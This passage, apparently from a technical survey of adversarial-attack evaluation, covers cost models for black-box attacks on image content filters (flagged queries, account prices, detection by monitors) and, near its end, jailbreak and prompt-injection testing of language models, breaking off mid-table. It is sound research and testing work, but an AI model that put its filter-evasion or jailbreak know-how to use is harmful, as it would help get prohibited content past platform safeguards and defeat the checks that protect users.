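Testers can have full access to the code and models while testing a system from end to end. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drew on tests of this kind on deployed products with millions of users. They often found the weakness in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it had to process something they were never meant to handle. Making each model more accurate wouldn't have fixed these faults, and a white-box test of each model in turn would probably have missed them.

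Evtimov and colleagues also found that the surrounding system slowed attackers down. Even testers who knew every component and parameter seldom succeeded on their first attempt. They therefore recommend that a system stop responding after several bad inputs, and they judge a defence by how much extra work it creates for an attacker. Nasr and colleagues similarly think that Magika only needs to be strong enough that it is no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences.

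This is a sensible goal for an operator, but it makes the result of a single end-to-end attack hard to interpret. Getting one file through Gmail took several steps besides fooling Magika, and one delivery can't show how much each step contributed. A better way to measure the harm caused by the model's weakness would be to send two versions of many malicious files, identical except for the changes aimed at Magika, and count the pairs in which only the altered version arrives.

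When an end-to-end attack fails, the tester should find out which component stopped it, if possible by switching components off one at a time in a private copy of the system. If the image filter survives because the site happens to shrink pictures, the tester should repeat the attack with pictures adapted to the resizing. If Gmail blocks a file because of a rule about its extension, the rule has worked, but the operator should know that the file would get through without it. Otherwise somebody may later remove the rule without realising that the system's security depends on it.

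It still makes sense to test the model alone first, because others can repeat the test. Anyone can download the classifier that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked, add the same resizing step and check their numbers. Researchers can't repeat the Gmail attack because Google has changed the system, and few outsiders would get permission to send malware through it anyway. Attacking the model with full access is also the easiest way to find weaknesses worth trying on the whole system. The researchers who studied Magika did this before they sent anything through Gmail.

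## How to count the cost of an attack

A tester with a private copy of an image filter can send it any number of pictures. On the live website, each blocked picture counts against the uploader's account, so the total number of queries is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. That total is the right measure when every query costs the same, as it does for a customer who pays Clarifai by the thousand. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it is the wrong measure for systems designed to catch bad content.

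### The price of a blocked picture

A query is flagged if the target classifies it as bad content. This depends only on the classifier's answer, so a puppy that the filter wrongly blocks is a flagged query, while a prohibited picture that gets through is not. Debenedetti and colleagues give the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

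The base cost $c_0$ applies to every query and covers things like time and bandwidth. The penalty $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged query, such as a slowed or suspended account.

They counted both kinds of query for several label-only attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier. Most ImageNet pictures show nothing a filter would block, so they treated each picture's original class as the bad one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a typical distance of 10 in the $\ell_2$ norm or 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. OPT and Sign-OPT are other label-only attacks, from 2018 and 2019.

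| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| $\ell_2$ | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| $\ell_2$ | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| $\ell_2$ | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least about half of each attack's queries were flagged. This is hard to avoid when an attack explores the decision boundary, because about half of all small steps there lead back to the blocked side.

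Suppose each upload takes one second (the base cost) and the site makes the account wait ten seconds after every blocked picture (the penalty). RayS then takes $328 + 244 \times 10 = 2{,}768$ seconds, and the $\ell_\infty$ version of HopSkipJump takes $3{,}591 + 1{,}789 \times 10 = 21{,}481$ seconds.

| Wait after each blocked picture | RayS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 minutes | 1 hour |
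| 10 seconds | 46 minutes | 6 hours |
| 1,000 seconds | 2.8 days | 20.7 days |

RayS is about eleven times as fast as HopSkipJump without a penalty, but only about seven times as fast with the longest wait, because a larger share of its queries are flagged. For each norm in the first table, the attacks with fewer total queries also had fewer flagged ones, so ranking them by total queries gives the right order. However, counting only total queries badly underestimates how long the attacks take on a site with penalties.

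### Trading flagged queries for ordinary ones

Designing an attack to avoid flagged queries can change the order. Debenedetti and colleagues made quieter versions of four attacks, which sent between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals, but most of them sent far more unflagged queries. The figures below for the quieter versions are calculated from the ratios they report on ImageNet.

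| Attack | Flagged, original | Flagged, quieter | Unflagged, original | Unflagged, quieter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS ($\ell_\infty$) | 244 | 103 | 84 | about 290 |
| HopSkipJump ($\ell_2$) | 953 | about 610 | 799 | about 1.1 million |
| OPT ($\ell_2$) | 4,975 | 686 | 4,756 | about 1.7 million |

OPT needs the most queries of all the original attacks, but its stealthier version sends fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump. Whether that version is the better attack depends on how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than an unflagged one.

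The quieter RayS is an easy choice because it sends 141 fewer flagged queries and only about 60 more queries in total. It therefore costs less even if the penalty for a flagged query is as small as the base cost of a query. Another version of RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and unflagged ones by 8%, so avoiding flagged queries doesn't always require more unflagged ones.

The quieter HopSkipJump is much harder to justify. It avoids about 340 flagged queries by sending about 1.13 million more queries in total. It therefore pays off only if

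$$c_{\text{flagged}} > \frac{1{,}130{,}000}{340}\,c_0 \approx 3{,}300\,c_0.$$

The extra queries alone would take 13 days at one upload a second. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that their $\ell_2$ attacks are practical against a real system.

### Estimating the penalty

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the penalty on a real site from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter (now X). Facebook blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations, but let users put 1,000 photographs in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they took to mean five to ten. They concluded that a flagged query should count as much as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. The break-even point for the quieter HopSkipJump falls inside this range, so the estimate is too rough to show which version has the lower total cost.

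They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had confidently labelled as unsafe. They counted the queries needed to reach a median change of 32/255, which is four times the common budget and visible to a viewer. RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The version designed to be flagged less often needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If a site like Facebook allowed seven flagged uploads per account, the original RayS would use up 25 accounts and the modified version 12.

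Nobody closed any accounts in this experiment. The detector's operator expects customers to send unsafe pictures, so it charges the same for every query. An uploader who can buy access to the detector a website uses may therefore avoid the website's penalty for unsafe uploads while developing the attack, as Bhagoji and colleagues suggested for Clarifai.

The calculation also treats the seventh violation as the end of an account, but Facebook's penalties rise in steps. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, most first violations bring only a warning. The seventh blocks the account from posting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and each later one for 30. The first seven flagged pictures therefore block posting for one day in total and the next three for 40, so no single value of $c_{\text{flagged}}$ fits every violation. *Disabling accounts* adds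 that Meta may remove an account after five violations, or after one if it is severe enough.

If the site closed accounts after five flagged pictures instead of seven, one attack would use up 35 accounts, and the attack with fewer flagged pictures would use up 16, still about half as many. The comparison between the attacks is therefore more reliable than either total.

### What a new account costs

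*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) includes accounts in the formula directly. It deals with people who cast dishonest votes to move a language model up or down a public ranking, but the same sum works for uploads. If an attack takes $N$ actions and each account allows $m$ of them, the cost is

$$\lceil N/m \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{once}},$$

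where the brackets mean rounding up and $c_{\text{once}}$ is a one-time cost of preparation. Each term suggests a different defence. Requiring a phone number to log in makes accounts more expensive, a stricter rate limit lowers $m$, and a puzzle before each vote makes every action more expensive. Without any defences, a dishonest voter would need only one account, and the preparation, at about $440, would be nearly the whole cost.

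Fake accounts can be cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) describes an index of what suppliers charge to get a fake account past the text-message check at sign-up. The global average was $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X. At $0.08 each, 25 accounts cost $2.00. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large supplier succeeded only 21% of the time. Even at that success rate, 25 working accounts would cost less than $10 at the average price.

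On these figures, the quieter attack saves the uploader a few dollars at most, too little to call account closures a severe penalty. But the price covers only the text message. A new account may not last long enough to be useful, because Facebook looks for fake accounts before it examines what they post, and Meta disables accounts created to get around its restrictions. The more accounts the uploader runs together, the easier they may be to link. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a paper on manipulating crowdsourced fact-checking, finds that accounts are by far the largest cost of such an attack. Its model uses a constant price per account for a few dozen accounts, but at a larger scale bulk discounts could lower the price and the effort of avoiding detection could raise it.

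### Ordinary queries are not free

Debenedetti and colleagues often simplified their formula by setting the base cost to zero, which is why their stealthier attacks could send over a million unflagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object to this in *Rewriting the Budget*, using the example of an attack on X that sends 100 flagged queries and a million ordinary ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. With a daily limit of 2,400 posts per account, the ordinary queries use up about 400 more if the attacker opens a new account each time one reaches the limit.

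An attacker could also keep using the same account day after day, though sending a million posts would then take almost 14 months. The cost of an ordinary query therefore depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. In one day, an account on X can make either ten flagged posts or 2,400 ordinary ones, so a flagged post costs 240 times as much. Over four days the ratio rises to 960, close to the lower end of the estimate by Debenedetti and colleagues, who assumed an attack lasting a few days. The quieter HopSkipJump becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 3,300, which on these assumptions would take about two weeks to reach.

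Salmani and colleagues use an equivalent formula, in which an ordinary query costs 1 and a flagged query costs $c^\star$. Dividing the earlier formula by $c_0$ gives

$$c^\star = 1 + \frac{c_{\text{flagged}}}{c_0}.$$

Most earlier attacks were designed for $c^\star = 1$, and the stealthier ones for an infinite $c^\star$. Salmani and colleagues adapted four attacks so they could be tuned to any value in between. They compared the original and adapted attacks at the same total cost, measuring how close the altered pictures were to the unaltered ones.

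The gain was small when flagged and ordinary queries were weighted similarly. With $c^\star = 2$, the median $\ell_2$ distance for HopSkipJump fell from 2.24 to 2.13 on one classifier. With $c^\star = 1{,}000$ and a larger budget, it fell from 23.72 to 12.28. The adapted attacks also did better than the quieter HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted. Some of the apparent tradeoff between reducing flagged queries and reducing ordinary ones therefore came from inefficient attacks.

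Salmani and colleagues tested ordinary research classifiers and decided for themselves how much each query counts against the attacker's budget, so their results show how to use a budget once those amounts are known. They also allow only two amounts, whereas a real site might punish some kinds of content more severely than others, or send pictures that narrowly pass the filter to a human reviewer.

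### Delay and indirect answers

With some systems, an attacker has to wait a long time for the decision or never sees it directly. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give the example of malware on a company's network, whose maker may learn that a detector has caught it only when it stops sending signals back. They criticise papers on attacks for leaving out this delay.

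Delay can reverse the choice between two attacks. Suppose the website takes an hour to decide on each picture and the uploader waits for each answer before choosing the next picture. With the counts from the commercial detector, RayS would take 225 hours (about nine days) and the quieter version 311 hours (about 13 days). The uploader would lose fewer accounts with the quieter version but wait longer.

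The total number of queries can also be a misleading measure of delay. HopSkipJump tries hundreds of random directions from the same point, and none of those queries depends on the answers to the others. An uploader with enough accounts could send them all at once and wait an hour for the whole batch. The delay then depends more on how many times the attacker has to wait for answers than on the number of queries.

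### Whether anyone notices

An attack may also fail because someone notices it. Eykholt and colleagues argue that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender, who can then block the accounts, tighten the rate limits or make the detectors more sensitive. They ran Square Attack 100 times against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and it needed 63 queries on average to succeed. Once added, simple monitors that looked for similar queries caught between 66 and 83 of the 100 runs, typically after about 20 queries.

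Hiding the attack among unrelated pictures made it slower. Against a model with adversarial training and a monitor, successful runs took an average of 3 rounds of queries without the extra pictures and 110 rounds with the largest number of extra pictures tested. Few of those pictures would be flagged on a real site, so a count of flagged queries would miss most of this extra effort. The experiment involved one attacker and no other users, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred blocked pictures from 25 accounts would stand out among the millions that a large site receives.

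An altered picture can also reveal the attack. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested whether cat pictures altered to look like dogs to a classifier survived JPEG compression and went unnoticed by software and by people. They compared Square Attack, two versions of the score-based attack SimBA, and their own attack, ECLIPSE. They counted a picture as surviving compression if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label fell by less than 0.05. They trained detectors to tell altered pictures from originals and measured their AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also asked 127 people to rate how altered the pictures looked.

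| Attack | Survived compression | Detector's AUC | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 2% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Square Attack | 15% | 0.96 | 9% |
| ECLIPSE | 19% | 0.50 | 63% |

SimBA-DCT fooled people best but almost never survived compression. Square Attack and SimBA-DCT needed fewer queries than the other two, but the detectors recognised their pictures more easily, so a low query count doesn't make an attack hard to notice. ECLIPSE had the best balance but needed a median of 8,125 queries. Panebianco and colleagues say it survived compression in 89% of cases, but that figure includes pictures that lost up to 0.3 of their confidence.

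These were laboratory tests, although the paper's subtitle refers to the real world. The survey participants knew to look for alterations, but a busy moderator may not be looking for them.

A picture that gets past the filter may still lead to a penalty later, when another user reports it or a moderator sees it. The cost formula leaves out these later penalties because it stops at the first success. An hour online may be enough for a spammer, but it is of little use to someone who wants the picture to stay up for a month. The operator can measure this by recording how long each altered picture stays online.

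### What a tester should report

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can weight them as they choose. For tests on language models, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead proposes a single success rate that gives less credit to successes that took more queries. This rate is convenient for ranking, but readers who would weight queries differently can't recover the counts from it. Query counts also don't measure computing done outside the target. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that two attacks that get the same number of answers from a target may use very different amounts of this computing.

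The operator of the image filter also needs more than a median. If the site closes accounts after seven flagged pictures, the operator needs to know how many attacks succeed within that limit, even if the median attack takes 79. The uploader may have many pictures and need only one that gets through easily. The tester should therefore plot the success rate against the number of flagged queries, and include the attacks that failed.

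Failures matter most for transfer attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues call these perfectly stealthy because the attacker sends the target no queries while building the picture. But the filter may still block the finished picture, and that upload is a flagged query. If each picture independently has a probability $p$ of getting through, the average number of flagged uploads before the first success is

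$$\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A weak transfer attack that succeeds on 10% of pictures will have an average of nine flagged before one gets through. An uploader who only needs any one of many pictures to get through would therefore lose far fewer accounts with this attack than with RayS, which had a median of 244 flagged queries for a single picture. An uploader who needs one particular picture to get through may not have that option.

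In a test on the live site, the tester should also record how many accounts the attack used, how long it took, how often it had to wait for answers, and when the operator's staff first noticed it. If the operator exempts the tester's accounts from suspension, the tester should work out when the site would have suspended them. Otherwise an attack that would have used up 25 accounts will appear to need only one.

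## Whether results from different attacks can be compared

Comparing attacks by their number of queries can be misleading if one attacker had more information or tools, even if the queries are counted in the same way. For example, one attacker uploading pictures to a site might learn only whether each was posted, while another also has a public model trained on similar pictures. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023 and found that researchers often ignored such differences. When they repeated some of the comparisons on equal terms, they got different results.

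### Sorting attacks by what the attacker has

The survey sorts attacks along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Queries before the real attempt | None, or some |
| What the target returns | The label, the top few scores, or all scores |
| How well the attacker's data match the target's training data | No overlap, partial overlap, or complete overlap |
| How much data the attacker has | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

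Overlap refers to the kinds of pictures and labels, so two collections of dog photographs can overlap completely without sharing any photographs. If the attacker downloads a trained model, Suya and colleagues judge overlap by the data used to train that model.

An attacker who sends no queries gets no answers, so the first two dimensions give four cases. With three levels of overlap and two amounts of data, that makes 24 combinations, and the survey lists no attack for 12 of them. Eight of those 12 involve an attacker with plenty of data that match the target's only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can collect pictures from the internet but few people can get a company's training data.

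Services that return only their top few scores are also common. Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes. Yet the survey found only one attack designed for this setting, a version of NES by Ilyas and colleagues. Such a method is needed mainly for targeted attacks, because the score for the desired class may be missing. In an untargeted attack, the true class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds.

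### When an attack with more information does worse

Suya and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adapting Square Attack. Like the version of NES, their attack starts from a photograph of the target class. They tested both attacks with up to 100,000 queries per picture, showing the attacker only the top label and its score.

Suya and colleagues' adapted Square Attack did much better than NES, which was designed for the same setting. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, beat the adapted attack over most of the range. If they had compared their attack only with NES, they would have reported a clear advance.

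Since an attacker can always ignore the scores, the result shows only that nobody had yet found a good way to use a single score. Much better attacks should be possible, since the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw all the scores succeeded almost every time. Until someone finds a better method, researchers who propose an attack for this setting should also compare it with attacks that need less information.

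### An advance that came from the surrogates

Tashiro and colleagues introduced ODS-RGF, an attack that uses the gradients of surrogate models to choose which directions to try on the target. They reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which used no surrogates. Suya and colleagues repeated the test but gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first builds an adversarial example on the surrogates and sends it to the target. It runs Square Attack only on the images for which that example fails.

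| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as the original Square Attack but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. Suya had published the idea behind Hybrid-Square with other colleagues before ODS-RGF appeared.

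A rough calculation shows where the savings could come from. Suppose that a share $p$ of the transferred examples work at once, and that the remaining pictures need an average of $m$ further queries. The overall average is then

$$1 + (1-p)\,m.$$

If the remaining pictures are as hard as the average picture was for Square Attack, $m$ is 2,317. An overall average of 117 then means that $p$ is about 95%, so most pictures would need only one query. The comparison with ODS-RGF therefore depends heavily on how well the surrogates match the target.

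Square Attack's average query count also varies with the test. It was 2,317 here but under 200 in its inventors' main ImageNet test, so a reader can't compare one attack's query count with another's from a different paper.

### What a shared benchmark can fix

One response is to run many attacks under the same conditions. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) used shared code to test 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks, in 14,950 evaluations. For the query-based attacks, they used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class. When they drew five different sets of 1,000, the ranking of the attacks hardly changed, although results for individual pictures varied widely. Some pictures resisted every attack or took very many queries, mostly because they were far from the decision boundary.

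MCG did best among the attacks that read scores, and CISA did best among those that read only the label. Both used surrogates. This confirms that surrogates help, but it doesn't show that MCG is a better algorithm than Square Attack, which used none. The benchmark has a separate category for score-based attacks with surrogates, but it groups label-only attacks together whether or not they use surrogates, so CISA is in the same category as HopSkipJump.

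The results also show that an easy test can hide differences between attacks. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, every score-based attack except NES succeeded on all the pictures, and NES succeeded on 79%. With a budget of 1/255, the best attack succeeded on only 31%.

Another problem is that the benchmark averages queries over successful attacks only. Suppose that one attack fools the target on 90 pictures with 100 queries each and on ten harder ones with 5,000 each, for an average of 590. A second attack that does the same on the 90 pictures but gives up on the harder ten has an average of 100. A ranking by average queries alone would favour the worse attack, but Zheng and colleagues report success rates next to the averages, so readers can spot this.

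### Equal iterations or equal time

Researchers have usually compared transfer attacks after the same number of iterations on the surrogate. Most of these attacks extend I-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Some add momentum, a running average of past gradients, while others calculate the gradient on altered copies of the picture. Untargeted attacks are conventionally run for ten iterations. There is no firm convention for targeted attacks, though one well-known paper used 40.

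An iteration of one attack can take far longer than an iteration of another. Suya and colleagues therefore ran 11 targeted attacks twice, first for 100 iterations each and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images. After 100 iterations, MIDI-FGSM was slightly less successful than SMI-FGSM, but it ran nearly twice as fast and was more successful when both had equal time. Its success rate rose from under 20% at 40 iterations to nearly 80% with more, and it reached the higher rate in less time than a third attack, Admix-FGSM, took to finish 40 iterations.

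Thirty minutes per batch is six minutes per picture, which an uploader could easily spare. The limit of 40 iterations therefore made MIDI-FGSM look weak for a reason that would not matter to most attackers. However, because the test used only 100 pictures, the margin of error at a 75% success rate is about 8.5 percentage points either way, so small differences between attacks may be due to chance.

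The ranking of query-based attacks can also depend on whether they are given equal queries or equal computing time. BayesOpt, a label-only attack, fits a statistical model to all the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. In a test on Inception v3, it succeeded more often than RayS when both had few queries. RayS did much better when both had the same computing time, because BayesOpt compares every query with every other one, which takes about a million comparisons after 1,000 queries. The uploader would care more about the number of queries, while someone attacking a model in an encrypted enclave on their own machine would care more about computing time.

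Time is an awkward measure because it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time on the same machine to keep their timings comparable, but other researchers can't combine those timings with their own. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) gives a more useful kind of result by reporting time and memory along with success. In one of its tests, a standard attack on a group of surrogates succeeded 45.2% of the time, took 5.4 minutes and used 18.4 gigabytes of memory. A version that used only some of the surrogates at each step succeeded 44.4% of the time, took 3.1 minutes and used 11.2 gigabytes.

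The largest recent benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), still fixes the number of iterations. It compares over a hundred transfer attacks, using ten iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. An older attack, VMI-FGSM, had an average success rate of 52.7%. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it did worse, which Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute to unfair comparisons in earlier papers. But VMI-FGSM averages the gradient over many points near the picture at every iteration, while simpler attacks calculate it once, so some of the attacks that lost to it might do better with equal computing time.

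These averages also include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Without the surrogate, the average for plain I-FGSM falls from 27.7% to 21.7%.

### When to stop an attack

More time helps only if the attacker knows when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that the pictures fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards, so an attacker who stopped as soon as the surrogates were fooled would do much worse than necessary. The surrogates' loss was also an unreliable guide to when to stop. In an untargeted attack on an adversarially trained classifier, success on the target peaked after about ten iterations, but the surrogates' loss kept rising until the end.

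Zheng and colleagues found that running an attack for more iterations can make it less effective. Most of their untargeted transfer attacks were close to their best after 50 iterations and then levelled off, but several attacks with momentum peaked at ten and then got worse. Taking smaller steps or periodically resetting the momentum prevented most of this decline. A longer run is therefore a fair test only if the attack's other settings suit the extra iterations.

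Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success rate stops rising. A tester can measure that rate, but an attacker without query access to the target cannot. If the tester reports the highest rate reached during the run, the attack has in effect used feedback from the target. The tester could avoid this by choosing the stopping point on a different model and using it unchanged on the target.

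How attacks compare also depends on the test. With a budget of 16/255, almost all the attacks fooled ordinary classifiers nearly every time, so the test couldn't separate them. On an adversarially trained classifier, the best and worst differed by about 30 percentage points, and the attack that led in most tests lost to two others on a second robust model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends a budget of 4/255 for untargeted transfer attacks, partly because larger changes may fool a model by damaging the picture. It advises against relying on the same budget for targeted attacks, because most of them then almost never succeed and the test again can't separate them.

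### Surrogates that share the target's training data

Researchers usually train the surrogate and the target on the same public dataset. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, say this gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. They give the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone seeking drugs might want to fool the model, but wouldn't have the hospital's pictures or know which categories of pain the model uses.

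Researchers split standard datasets so that the surrogate and target models shared between none and all of their training images, and varied how many classes the two had in common. Each model always trained on half of the original data, so the amount of data couldn't explain the results. Less overlap could greatly reduce the attack's success, but success did not rise steadily with overlap, and the pattern differed between datasets. An attacker who knew roughly how much data the two models shared couldn't predict the result.

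Richards and colleagues also designed an attack for this situation. It repeatedly hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes and averages the resulting changes to the picture, so it doesn't depend on a class the target may lack. They report that this lets the attacker estimate a minimum success rate in advance.

The transfer experiments by Suya and colleagues had the usual advantage that the surrogates resembled the targets. All were ImageNet classifiers, and three of the four surrogates were smaller versions of targets. The comparison of attacks given equal time is still informative because every attack used the same surrogates, but an uploader should expect lower success rates against a company's private filter.

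Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied mismatches between the surrogate and the target, separately and in combination. They collected pictures for three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, once through Bing and once through Google. They trained 72 classifiers with three designs and four balances between the classes, and ran almost 13,000 tests. Attacks transferred worst when the surrogate and the target had different designs. In about a quarter of the comparisons, simple changes such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square worked better than a computed attack. These comparisons allowed visible damage to the pictures, which helps the simple changes.

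The balance between classes also mattered. When a class made up only 20% of the target's training data, its pictures were easy to disguise as the other class, but the other class's pictures were very hard to disguise as the rare one. If prohibited pictures are rare in the image filter's training data, the uploader may find it easier to disguise a prohibited picture as a permitted one than the reverse.

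However, similar designs don't guarantee that an attack will transfer. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairs of 12 classifiers and found that attacks transferred well within a family of designs, but also between some quite different families. The training method made a clearer difference. Attacks rarely transferred between ordinary and adversarially trained models, but often did between models trained in the same way.

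A benchmark that uses only ordinary surrogates may therefore make adversarially trained targets look safer than they are. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates that letting the attacker choose either kind of surrogate multiplies the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 (an increase of 12.58 percentage points) and by 2.15 on ImageNet (an increase of 4.22 points).

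To find out which shared property helps an attack transfer, a researcher has to hold the others constant. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does this by comparing pairs of detectors that match in their other measured properties. It also swaps the surrogate and the target, because an attack may transfer better in one direction than the other.

### Estimating the risk from unknown surrogates

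An operator can't test every surrogate that an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest choosing a few that vary widely in their similarity to the target. They compare two networks' internal responses to the same inputs and score their similarity from 0 to 1. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another. The operator would choose at least one surrogate that scores above about 0.55 against the target and at least one that scores below about 0.35, and preferably five or more in total. The operator would then attack the target with examples from each surrogate and use regression to estimate the overall risk.

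This method suits an operator because it needs the target's internals, which the operator has and the attacker doesn't. But Cox and Bunzel propose it without testing it, so the accuracy of its estimates is still unknown. It also aims to estimate a rate over many pictures. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites earlier work that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen model. The rate is therefore a reliable guide for someone uploading many pictures, but not for someone uploading only one.

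### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To show that one attack algorithm is better than another, a researcher should test both on the same target, with the same preprocessing, pictures, goal and perturbation budget. Both attacks should also receive the same kind of output from the target, the same surrogates and data, and the same limits on computing time, total queries and flagged queries. For language models, the same judge should decide whether each attack succeeded.

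Within those limits, researchers should be free to choose how each attack uses its resources. An attack may run without using the scores, take smaller steps or run for more iterations, provided that the researcher chooses these settings without using answers from the target that the attacker wouldn't have. Forcing every attack to use the same settings can be as unfair as giving one of them an extra surrogate.

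The operator of the image filter doesn't need to compare the attacks on equal terms. If good surrogates are free to download, the operator should assume that the uploader has them, even though Square Attack was designed to work without any. The useful figure is the share of pictures on which at least one attack the uploader could run succeeds, which is the image-by-image count that the 2019 guide recommends.

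## Testing language models through their interfaces

The uploader has to keep a picture recognisable, so a tester can limit how much each colour value may change. Someone attacking a chatbot doesn't have to keep the text close to any original. For example, if a company wants its chatbot to refuse to help with fraud, a user can seek the same help by completely rewording the request or spreading it over a long conversation.

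The tester also needs a judge to decide whether an attack worked. For a classifier, a program can do this by comparing two labels. A chatbot may refuse, give a vague summary, give a confident but nonsensical answer, or give usable instructions, and careful readers can disagree about whether answers between a refusal and usable instructions count as successes.

Answers also vary from run to run, because the service usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. (A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens.) The chatbot may therefore refuse a request and answer the same request a minute later.

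Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, which come from a model's own users, from prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its own user. (Milad Nasr also led the work on Gmail's scanner.)

### Four kinds of attack

Attacks that use only the interface mostly fall into four groups:

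- Fixed templates wrap any request in a text that somebody wrote in advance.
- Repeated sampling sends a request many times, often with small random changes, until one answer goes wrong.
- Guided search uses a second language model as the attacker. It proposes a prompt, sees the target's answer and a score, and uses them to propose a better prompt.
- Human testers also learn from each answer, but they choose the next prompt themselves.

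The success of a guided search depends heavily on the attacker model. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran one such attack on the open model Qwen3-8B with four different attacker models, and the success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. Two of the attacker models, both from OpenAI, sometimes refused to help. The most successful was Vicuna-13B, an older model with little training in refusal. Someone who tried all four on each request would have succeeded on 88% of requests.

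White-box attacks also exist for language models, but gradients are harder to use on text than on images. An attacker can change a pixel's colour slightly but can only swap one token for another, and a small change in wording may change the answer unpredictably. The best-known white-box attack, GCG, tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find 20 tokens to add to a request. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

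Hong and colleagues tested four white-box and 16 black-box attacks on five open models. The best white-box attack beat the best black-box attack on four of the models, though on one of these by a single percentage point. On the fifth, Qwen3-8B, the best black-box attack succeeded 97% of the time and the best white-box attack 78%. A tester who has a language model's parameters should therefore still run black-box attacks on it.

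### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An attack that succeeds on only 1% of attempts ($p = 0.01$) will probably work at least once in 100 independent attempts ($k = 100$), because the probability of at least one success is $1 - (1 - p)^k = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

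Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this can distort a comparison. An earlier paper reported that a new attack on Llama 2 succeeded 89% of the time and GCG 31%. The new attack sampled 392 answers to each request under various settings and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

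The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. The table shows three invented sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
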